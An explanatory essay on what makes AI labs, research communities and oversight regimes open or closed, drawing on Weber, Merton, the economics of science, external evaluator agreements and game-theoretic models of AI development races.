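# Open and closed institutions in AI development: what the distinction means and how it is measured

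## What it means for an AI institution to be open or closed

Writers on artificial intelligence commonly classify the organisations that build, study and regulate it as open or closed. As a working definition, an open institution is one whose results, inputs, decisions or membership outsiders can obtain, check or join without its case-by-case consent. A closed institution decides case by case which outsiders may do so. Few organisations fit either description completely. A company can give away its main product without explaining its decisions, while another can restrict access to its product but let inspectors work in its offices.

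The labels already affect government policy. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reported in August 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that a White House framework for reviewing advanced models before release would cover only the most powerful closed models, at least for now. Supporters of open models, including the chipmaker Nvidia, argue that defenders need systems they can study and adapt. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says he does not oppose open models but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Evidence could help settle when openness improves scrutiny, when restriction improves safety, and whether one institution can manage both.

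### How developers make a model, and how others reach it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from very large amounts of data, mostly text. Developers write code that defines the model's structure (its architecture) and code that trains it. The training code runs on thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is known as "compute". During training, the program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

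*Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, adds two easily overlooked parts: the filters and other safety systems that shape how a model responds to its users, and the operational metadata, meaning the logs, audit trails and performance records generated as people use it. The paper also stresses that developers cannot take back model weights once they have published them. They cannot easily patch a fault in those weights either, because fixing a badly trained model may require retraining it from scratch.

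People outside the developer get access to a model as a file or as a service. The service may be a web page to type into or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Open or Closed AI Dilemma* explains that with a web page, the developer keeps ownership and users see none of the internal components. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through a service run by the developer or a partner. It is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds.

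Weights are the result of training and contain no instructions for repeating it. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, a French explainer from November 2026, says that publishers of open-weight models hand over the final result and keep the manufacturing process. This is a better comparison than CNN's, which misleadingly likens an open-weight model to a blueprint and a closed model to the finished product.

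Downloadable files normally come with a licence that sets the terms on which others may use, change and share them, and these terms vary widely. Meta lets anyone download its model Muse Spark Open, but a business with more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model as a service, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Chinese lab DeepSeek uses permissive terms with no such revenue limit. A licence may not control how a model is used once its weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it, and concludes that physical possession of the weights matters more for governance than the legal restrictions on them.

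"Open source AI" is a stricter term than "open-weight". In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative reserves the term for systems that people are free to use, study, modify and share, freedoms that require code and information about the data as well as weights.

Access, meaning what an institution lets others use, is also distinct from transparency, meaning how much it discloses about what it does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave access without much transparency when it released its gpt-oss models. Anyone can download them under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the information behind their architecture and training is not open. Conversely, a developer can publish a model card, a short fact sheet on performance, intended uses and limits, for a model that nobody outside can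 download.

### Labs, research communities and oversight regimes

A lab is an organisation that trains models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps its models' weights to itself and sells access. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is much more open. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites it for its powerful, fully open source models and the evaluation frameworks it has released alongside them. Some labs release some models openly and keep others proprietary. Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open weight model, shortly after Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it means to keep proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally does not open source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. So "an open lab" often means a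 lab with at least one open release.

A research community, such as the one around a machine-learning conference, has no single owner. Entry is open because anyone may submit a paper, but the judging is largely closed. A few reviewers, usually anonymous, assess each paper, and the organisers publish those that are accepted. Many researchers defend this arrangement because anonymous reviewers can be frank. Plenty of AI research is now released without review. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) lists the trend of announcing results in blog posts and preprints, which are papers that have not yet been reviewed, among concerns about transparency. Anyone can read this work, but readers have to assess its quality themselves.

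An oversight regime consists of a rule and the office that applies it, such as the European Union's AI Act and the European Commission. According to TechCentral.ie, the Act exempts genuinely open source models from certain documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The regime itself can also be more or less open, since anyone can read the Act but the public may never see the documents that companies file under it.

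### Four things that can be open

Paris and colleagues studied what "open" means outside computing. They collected the records of 224,123 academic articles with "open" or "openness" in the title and analysed 98 concepts from them, ranging from open markets to open-label drug trials. They found that access, inspection, redistribution, reuse and collaboration are separate ideas. Discussion of AI has borrowed mainly from open source software, where access to the source code brings most of the others with it. An AI institution can allow some of these without the others, so four objects need separate names: artefacts, knowledge, decisions and inspection.

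Artefacts are the shareable products of AI research, such as weights, code, data and papers. When most people call a model open, they are thinking of its artefacts.

Knowledge means how the developers built the system and what they learned about it. An outsider can have an artefact, such as a model's weights, without this knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), independent researchers who download the weights can test a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and study its internal workings, which some safety research requires and an API does not permit. But they cannot reproduce the training from start to finish without the datasets and training code.

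Openness in decision-making concerns who decides whether to train a model, whether to release it and when to stop, and on what grounds. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between open-access resources and commons. A pasture is open access if anyone may graze animals on it, but it is a commons only if its users have the collective right to set the grazing rules. By that test, an ordinary open-weight release is open access but not a commons, because anyone may copy and change the model while the publisher alone decides what goes into the next version. Paris and colleagues similarly observe that collaboration on open models usually depends on a closed entity that keeps control of the original. They name an exception, the BigScience Workshop, an open research collaboration whose participants built datasets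 and models together.

Inspection is the right to check, which goes beyond reading what an institution chooses to publish. As Paris and colleagues observe, model cards and similar documents do not always make an audit possible, partly because most outsiders lack the resources for one. Inspection can cover either the model or the organisation. Anyone with the weights can test the model, but inspecting the organisation means examining its incident records and unreleased models and questioning its staff, which downloading the weights does not make possible.

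*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* describes the current debate as increasingly about which elements developers disclose, to whom, and under what conditions. These three questions apply to each of the four objects. A lab may disclose its test results but not its training data. It may give access to everybody, paying customers, a regulator, or a few named people. It may attach no conditions, require a licence, or reserve the right to redact passages before anyone else reads them.

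### Two labs on the grid

OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights to everyone on permissive terms, but it has kept most of the knowledge behind them closed. OpenAI made the decision to release the weights, and it will decide whether to release a successor. Anyone may inspect the model without asking, but this permission covers only the model.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic wrote that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives access to external evaluators, who are people or organizations outside the developer that test its models or inspect its practices, and lets them report. The first to receive access like an employee's was a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit based in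 Berkeley, California. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* set out the terms. In November, METR published a separate study that it had begun earlier, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The grid below draws on these sources and CNN's account of closed models.

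| Object | Open to whom | About what | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Users of the service | Claude's answers, without the weights | Anthropic runs the model and can monitor misuse |
| Knowledge | The public, through METR's study | METR's main conclusions on the pace of research, without most of the key evidence | Anthropic may redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did, and whether findings depend on it |
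| Decisions | METR and its readers | Anthropic's practices and incidents | METR may report on them; the reported terms include no right to take part in them |
| Inspection | Six METR employees; other evaluators with narrower access | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR may question in public |

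METR's study shows why the last column matters so much. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the redacted evidence instead of trusting Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR has no AI model to sell, but it falls well short of letting readers examine the evidence themselves.

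Such terms are also negotiable. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as of October 5, 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Under one of them, the evaluator Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

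gpt-oss is usually called open and Claude closed, but these labels leave out the missing training information for gpt-oss and the inspectors who have access inside Claude's developer. Which arrangement allows better scrutiny depends on the kind of fault. Thousands of outsiders with a model's weights may find bias in its answers or a gap between its advertised and actual behaviour, and no company can stop them from publishing what they find. They cannot examine a model that has not been released, so a few inspectors with access inside the lab are far better placed to detect whether it is cutting corners on one.

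### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on openness, and much confusion comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires another. Formal models show when sharing would raise or lower risk under certain assumptions, but not whether real labs meet those assumptions. Definitions specify what a word covers, so that two people can classify the same release alike. Disclosure scores measure how much companies tell the public, without establishing that it is true. Publication records show what researchers release, and surveys record what they say about sharing, which often differs from what they do. Experiments come closest to measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, but only for the tasks and models tested. A case history can follow one release decision from the initial argument to the consequences,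 but can't show what would have happened under the opposite choice. Inspectors' reports cover material that none of these methods reach, within the limits of the lab's terms. Laws specify who may demand which information, but an office with the right to demand documents may lack the staff to read them.

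## Ideal types: open science and closed research

Most AI organisations mix open and closed practices, so it helps to compare them with a clear description of each pure form. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) called such a description an ideal type. To build one, a researcher chooses a point of view, collects traits scattered across real cases, exaggerates the ones that matter from that point of view, and combines them into a consistent picture. Weber called the result a utopia because it exists nowhere in pure form.

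Weber's example of an ideal type was the medieval "city economy". He constructed it by accentuating the features that made an economy a city economy, not by averaging the economies of all known cities. A historian can then compare a particular town with the type, see how closely it matches, and try to explain the differences.

The word "ideal" implies no praise here, since Weber remarked that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions. He also warned that writers easily slip from describing a type to recommending it, as when a historian describes the "essence" of Christianity and includes mainly what he finds valuable in it. Writers can easily make the same mistake with "open", because the word is a compliment in ordinary speech.

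Some scholars reject the method altogether. In *How are Social-Scientific Concepts Formed?*, Drysdale reports that the critics Oakes and Burger trace Weber's ideas to the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, whose arguments Oakes considers invalid. Drysdale replies by rebuilding the theory from Weber's 1904 essay on objectivity, which separates concepts from judgments. An ideal type is a concept that researchers use to form explanations, which they can then test. A mixed case like Meta therefore doesn't refute the types, which fail only if comparing real labs with them explains nothing.

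### Why groups open and close

In *Open and Closed Relationships* (English translation, 1947), Weber called a social relationship open if its rules do not deny participation to anyone who wishes to take part and is actually in a position to do so. It is closed to the extent that the rules exclude certain people, limit their participation or attach conditions to it. A developer that posts its model weights for everyone has opened them in Weber's sense even if few people own the hardware to run them, because his definition only requires openness to people who are in a position to take part.

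Closure is a matter of degree. Weber placed a ticketed theatre audience between an exclusive club and a party rally whose organisers want as large a crowd as possible. Paying users of a model's API resemble the theatre audience, since anyone with the money can get access, but only to use the model.

He argued that members keep a group open when they expect to benefit from newcomers, and close it when they expect to gain more from a monopoly. He listed three motives for closing: maintaining quality, which often brings prestige and even profit; a shortage of things to consume; and a shortage of opportunities to earn. Concern for quality usually accompanies one of the two economic motives. Groups also tend to expand first and become exclusive later. Guilds and city-states sought members when they needed numbers for security, and restricted entry when they wanted to protect the value of membership.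 OpenAI moved in the same direction when, having begun by promising to publish its research, it later withheld most details of its leading models.

AI companies say they withhold dangerous knowledge to protect outsiders, a reason that is not on Weber's list. But his remark about mixed motives still applies. Anthropic gives both security and commercial reasons for not publishing everything, and a reader of a redacted page cannot tell which of them led to the redaction.

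### Merton's four norms

The best-known description of the open type comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he named four norms that scientists feel bound by, which he inferred from their habits, their writings and their indignation when someone breaks the rules.

Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the race, nationality or reputation of the person making it. "Communism", which later writers often call communalism, means that the scientific community owns findings in common and the discoverer keeps only the recognition, such as having a law named after them, as Boyle did. Disinterestedness can hold even among selfish scientists. Merton thought fraud was rare because fellow experts check the results, and he saw no good evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. Organised scepticism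 means suspending judgment until a claim has passed tests of evidence and logic, even if a church or government supports it.

Common ownership of findings implies a duty to publish them. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". The chemist Henry Cavendish left important discoveries unpublished, and Merton quotes the novelist Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social". Scepticism also requires publication, because nobody can check a result they can't see. The economist Paul David argued in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003) that progress depends on rapid and wide disclosure, so that others can quickly discard unreliable findings or confirm sound ones.

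Merton also wrote that scientists have more reason to evade the norms when they deal mainly with laypeople, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. An AI company is in that position when it announces test results directly to customers and investors without giving experts enough detail to repeat the tests.

Merton presented his norms both as moral rules and as something science needs in order to produce knowledge. The second claim lacks support. Von Schomberg (2024), in *Towards a New Ethos of Science or a Reform of the Institution of Science?*, notes that nobody has produced substantial evidence that the norms make science function better. He also finds Merton's idea of openness too narrow, because it covers sharing results but leaves out what he calls mutual responsiveness, which includes an obligation to answer other people's arguments. For example, a lab that publishes a paper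 and ignores every question about it can still satisfy Merton's norm of common ownership.

### Two ways to reward a discovery

Merton argued that ambitious people give their findings away because recognition depends on publication. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed this into an economic theory, first in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and then in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). They distinguish science from technology by how each community rewards its researchers, regardless of subject or method. Under the priority rule, open science rewards the first person to disclose a finding. In proprietary research, which they call technology, the owner of a finding earns income from it while others cannot freely use it. A machine-learning researcher who moves from a university to a company may therefore change systems while running the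 same experiments. Azoulay (2024) still used this contrast to introduce the subject at a National Bureau of Economic Research training course.

Both systems exist because knowledge can't easily be traded like ordinary goods. As Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) explain in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, any number of people can use a finding without using it up. Once it exists, society gains most by letting everyone have it. But if everyone can have it free, a private producer may not recover the cost of the research. Findings are also hard to sell, because buyers want to know what a finding is before they pay, and once they know, the seller can hardly stop them from benefiting. Governments can pay for research out of taxes and have the results published, or they can let producers exclude others through patents, copyright or secrecy. Exclusion leaves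 useful knowledge underused, but the prospect of profit gives firms a reason to pay for research.

The priority rule also addresses a supervision problem. Outsiders find scientific work very hard to monitor, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Toward a new economics of science*, but they can judge and reward a published result. Rewarding only the winner would leave many capable researchers with nothing, so most scientists also receive a fixed salary. Dasgupta and David thought this system worked well but was delicate. They concluded in 1985 that the two communities' goals conflict, so open science needs continuing public subsidy.

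### One researcher, two employers

Suppose a researcher discovers a cheaper way to train a model. She can publish it now or keep it secret for a year, during which somebody else will find and publish it with probability *p*. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose credit for being first is worth 10 units to a university researcher. If she keeps her result secret for a year, she can prepare follow-up papers worth another 3, but she gets nothing if a rival publishes first. If the probability of that is *p*, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 13 on average, compared with 10 for publishing now. She publishes if *p* is 0.3, because waiting is then worth only 9.1, but waits if *p* is 0.1, because waiting is then worth 11.7. The two options are equal when *p* is 3/13, or about 0.23.

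Now suppose she makes the discovery at a company, where her bonus rises with profits. The method earns the company an extra $10 million over the year if competitors lack it, but only $2 million if they have it too, because they cut their prices. A paper would bring another $1 million in benefits such as easier recruitment, so publishing is worth $3 million. Secrecy is worth (1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 2, which is $7.6 million when *p* is 0.3. (For simplicity, this assumes a rival's discovery affects the whole year's profit.) She keeps the method secret, and would publish only if *p* were above 0.875.

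If there is a 30% risk that a rival gets there first, the same person publishes the result in the university job but keeps it secret in the other. The university example also shows that the priority rule does not guarantee prompt openness, because the rule relies on researchers' fear of rivals, and a researcher with few rivals can wait with little risk.

These figures leave out a further weakness of secrecy. *The simple economics of research portfolios* points out that anyone who knows a problem has been solved also knows that it is solvable. It cites a history of the device which estimates that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor at the end of 1947 "from the mere knowledge" that it was possible. A company that boasts of its low training costs may raise *p* without revealing anything about its method.

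### Trade secrets and state secrets

The commercial form of the closed type relies heavily on trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The protection can last indefinitely, but it does not stop competitors from using the same information if they discover it independently. Patents restrict the use of an invention but not knowledge of it, since the inventor must publish how it works in return for the right to prevent others from using it for a limited time.

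Merton thought that treating technology as private property was incompatible with common ownership of findings. He quoted an 1897 American court decision which held that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". He also observed that some scientists had begun to patent their work to make sure that the public could use it.

When Merton republished his essay after the war, he added a note that the explosion at Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. By then, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had introduced a new kind of closed research by creating a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the fuel for a nuclear chain reaction) and using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Lawyers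 came to call such information "born secret", because it fell into the category without any official having to classify it. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Yet the Act also required the commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, on the grounds that progress needs a free exchange of ideas and criticism.

The owner of a trade secret can choose to publish it, but a scientist holding restricted data cannot, even if she is willing to give up the advantage. Peer review can continue in restricted research, since colleagues with security clearance can check one another's work. But as Weber noted, a group that is closed to outsiders may also close parts of itself to its own members. When officials give people access only to the information they need for their jobs, the person who would have spotted a mistake may never see it.

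Nuclear secrecy has an important limit as a model for AI. A stolen bomb design was of little use without fissionable material, which governments could guard separately, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers, which may be expensive but are on general sale.

### Scientists who keep secrets and companies that publish

The sociologist Ian Mitroff compared Merton's norms with scientists' actual behaviour by interviewing 42 leading scientists who studied the moon rocks, over three and a half years of the Apollo missions. In 1974 he reported that they also followed counter-norms, each the reverse of one of Merton's. They protected new findings to secure priority, judged work by its author's reputation, competed for funding and recognition, and promoted their own theories dogmatically.

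Merton had already answered a similar objection. During the First World War, scientists on both sides denounced the enemy's science, which broke the norm of universalism. But their critics could call this bias only because they still accepted the norm. The same defence applies to secrecy where colleagues disapprove of it, but not where they regard it as ordinary prudence, and that seems to vary from place to place. *To Share or Not to Share?*, which analyses data on 1,251 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 US universities, finds that the behaviour of peers and the attitudes of senior figures influence whether scientists withhold information, beyond what individual factors explain.

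Mitroff's evidence shows that open science tolerates delay and favouritism, so university researchers cannot be assumed to share everything at once. But open science and closed research still differ in what they ultimately reward. Scientists who hide a finding to secure priority still intend to publish it, since they get no credit otherwise, whereas the owner of a trade secret can keep it indefinitely.

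Many companies do not fit the closed type neatly, because they publish research. In 2017, eight Google researchers released "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Competitors built on it. Truth on the Market's *AI's Scientific Ethos and the Moat That Wouldn't Hold* attributes this to the norms of AI research, which it says prevent any single firm from keeping knowledge to itself for long.

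Firms also have their own reasons to publish, one of which is recruitment. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses the tension between companies and employees who have a "taste for science", meaning that they value open disclosure for its own sake. Publishing can weaken the company's position, but banning it makes the job less attractive to the people the company wants to hire. Another reason is learning from others. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that a firm must do research itself to recognise and use what others discover, an ability they called absorptive capacity. This explains why firms do research, but not why they publish it. The usual explanation for publishing is that it keeps researchers in contact with others in their field, so they hear about new work sooner and understand it better.

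Both reasons are compatible with the closed type, because the firm still publishes for its own ends and managers can decide paper by paper. In the example above, the company would publish if the paper brought benefits worth more than $5.6 million. A firm may release a hundred papers a year and hold back the one its competitors most want, so publication counts alone are not enough to classify it. The transformer paper is harder to reconcile with the closed type. Google may have highly valued its researchers' freedom to publish, or it may have failed to foresee what the idea would be worth to competitors, and the outcome looks the same in either case.

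### The types on observable features

The most useful features for comparing institutions are those that show what an institution does by default. The table compares both types on five features, alongside a typical university group, Ai2, and Anthropic, an example of a frontier company (one that trains the most capable models).

| Feature | Open type | Closed type | University group | Ai2 | Anthropic |
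|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Credit for disclosing first | Profit or security from keeping others out | Credit, posts and grants; sometimes patents | Scientific influence; no profit aim | Revenue from a service that competitors cannot copy; scientific reputation |
| Default on publication | Publish; withholding needs a reason | Withhold; publishing needs permission | Publish, often after a delay; data and code vary | Publish, including data and code for its fully open models | Withhold weights and key methods; publish selected research |
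| Who reviews | Anyone competent | People the institution selects | Anonymous peers, then any reader | Peers, and anyone who examines the releases | Staff, chosen external evaluators, and peers for what it publishes |
| Who may join | Anyone able to contribute | People the institution admits | Students and staff by selection | Staff by hiring; anyone may build on the releases | Staff by hiring; a few evaluators by agreement |
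| How errors surface | Outsiders find and publish them | Insiders find them, or a failure or leak exposes them | Criticism and failed attempts to repeat the work | Outsiders can trace faults back to the training data | Internal tests, users' complaints and evaluators' reports |

Ai2 is close to the open type on publication and on how errors surface. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists training data, code and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) among what Ai2 shares in its fully open releases. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used this material from Ai2's Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. They could not have searched the training data for those copies if they had only had the weights. Ai2 chose this example to promote its approach, so it illustrates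 how outsiders can find such faults, but not how often they do. Ai2 is much closer to Anthropic on membership, because both choose whom to hire.

Outsiders can check some of these features fairly easily. Admission rules, job offers and agreements with evaluators are documented, although an agreement does not show how thorough the evaluation was. Grants and revenue are often public, but outsiders cannot tell from them what mattered most to the person who decided to publish or withhold a result. Outsiders can also count an institution's papers, but they cannot calculate the share of its findings that it publishes, because only insiders know how many it has withheld.

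Errors are the hardest feature to measure, and counting the publicly known ones favours closed institutions. If two labs make the same mistakes and outsiders can examine only one of them, that lab will have the longer public list of faults. A short list may mean careful work or good concealment. Researchers can make a fairer comparison by recording who found each error that came to light and how long it had gone unnoticed. This still leaves out errors that nobody has found or that insiders have kept secret.

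## Models of when sharing raises or lowers risk

Theorists have studied whether openness makes people safer by asking who would gain from a shared finding and what they would do next. Some of their models concern accidents, which happen when competing developers rush and neglect safety. Others concern misuse, in which someone uses published research to attack people. Sharing can reduce one danger while increasing the other, so knowing how open an institution is does not settle whether its openness makes anyone safer.

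### Bostrom's forms of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published an early analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in 2017. He distinguished several things a lab could share and judged each separately. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work regularly at conferences, so he was asking whether a fairly open field should open further.

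He thought "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable" in the near term, because it would spread existing techniques more quickly. He expected the gains from faster AI to outweigh the harms, but made exceptions for things like code for autonomous weapons. He also noted that sharing data may threaten users' privacy. He was less sure about the medium term. A lab that chooses to open up probably speeds up progress, but a rule forcing every lab to do so might slow it by removing the profits that pay for research.

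For the long term, he asked how openness would affect two problems that very advanced AI would create. The control problem is how to make such systems do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control the systems to use them for the common good.

| What a lab shares | Bostrom's long-term verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Probably harmful close to the arrival of advanced AI, less so long before | Brings competitors closer together |
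| Data | Much the same as for code | Many data sets suit only one application, so they matter less to research |
| Safety techniques | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can use and improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Builds trust between competitors |

These verdicts are based on giving future generations the same weight as people alive today, which makes avoiding extinction more important than getting benefits quickly. Bostrom accepted that someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to favour openness, because faster progress might bring those people large benefits within their lifetimes.

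His main argument against sharing code and science is that it would put more developers close to the front, because if they all have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A lab with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but a lab with one month's lead would lose first place to a competitor, perhaps a less careful one. A safety measure that makes the system run much more slowly creates the same problem. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

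The argument applies less to research published many years earlier, which would have spread anyway. A lab could therefore publish at first and close later. But Bostrom argued that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness doesn't assure rivals that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already modelled the worry about close races as a game. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

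A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. It compares two options:

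- If it overtakes the leader, its expected payoff equals its own safety level, which must be below *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The follower holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win.

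If the leader publishes some of its research and halves the gap to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%, even though the teams' attitudes have not changed.

Sharing may change those attitudes, however. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. If publication halves both the gap and the enmity, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4. Sharing research makes this race more dangerous only if it shrinks the gap proportionally more than the enmity. A leader that is far enough ahead can share some research without becoming less safe, since at an enmity of 0.5 any gap above 0.5 allows complete safety.

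*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a more deliberate exchange, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Sometimes both sides have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

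### Knowing where rivals stand

Telling competitors how capable a system is differs from telling them how to build it. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* warns that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, but the paper's formulas support a weaker claim. The table applies these formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum, and a higher maximum means capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

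| What each team knows | Probability of disaster, maximum capability 0.5 | Probability of disaster, maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 19% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 23% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research in 2013, when labs knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Once teams know their own capability, revealing their rivals' can either lower or raise the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also reports two opposing effects, including that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability.

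In the race model, each team chooses its safety level once, without watching the others, so the model leaves out another benefit of transparency. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that push a technology forward and decide when to stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot observe one another properly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will stop first. Information about rivals' progress could therefore help labs slow down together, though it can also encourage a close follower to speed up.

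### Does safety always cost speed?

The race model depends heavily on the assumption that every precaution slows a team down. The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same assumption, describing safety as a tax on capability. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. For instance, an AI agent that deletes its users' files is both unsafe and hard to sell. If precautions did not slow teams down, the leader in the model would choose complete safety however small its lead.

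The model also leaves out safety methods that teams could share. Suppose we extend the model to include a new method that halves how much a given level of safety slows a team down. With the narrower gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level was 0.2 without the method. Repeating the derivation shows that this level rises to 0.4 if both teams have the method. If only the follower has it, the leader's level falls to about 0.13, because the follower has become a stronger competitor. If only the leader has it, the leader can choose complete safety.

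The last result complicates Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good". As long as safety measures slow development, a technique that reduces the delay is also a competitive advantage, and a leader that shares it loses some of its lead. But the case for secrecy holds only when the lab that makes the discovery is ahead and everybody knows it. If the follower makes the discovery, publishing it raises the leader's safety level from 0.13 to 0.4, so a lab that doesn't know whether it is ahead has good reason to publish.

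Experiments with race games cannot test whether safety slows development, because the rules assume that it does. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but unsafe choices add to its risk of losing everything. Experiments can show who takes the risks, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the players who are behind. This suggests that sharing research could make followers more careful by helping them catch up, although it would leave the leader less room for caution. Catching up can have the opposite effect on the follower in the theory presented in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). When rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

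### If every lab published everything

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about code and science. In Gan's model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the prospects of all three. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds.

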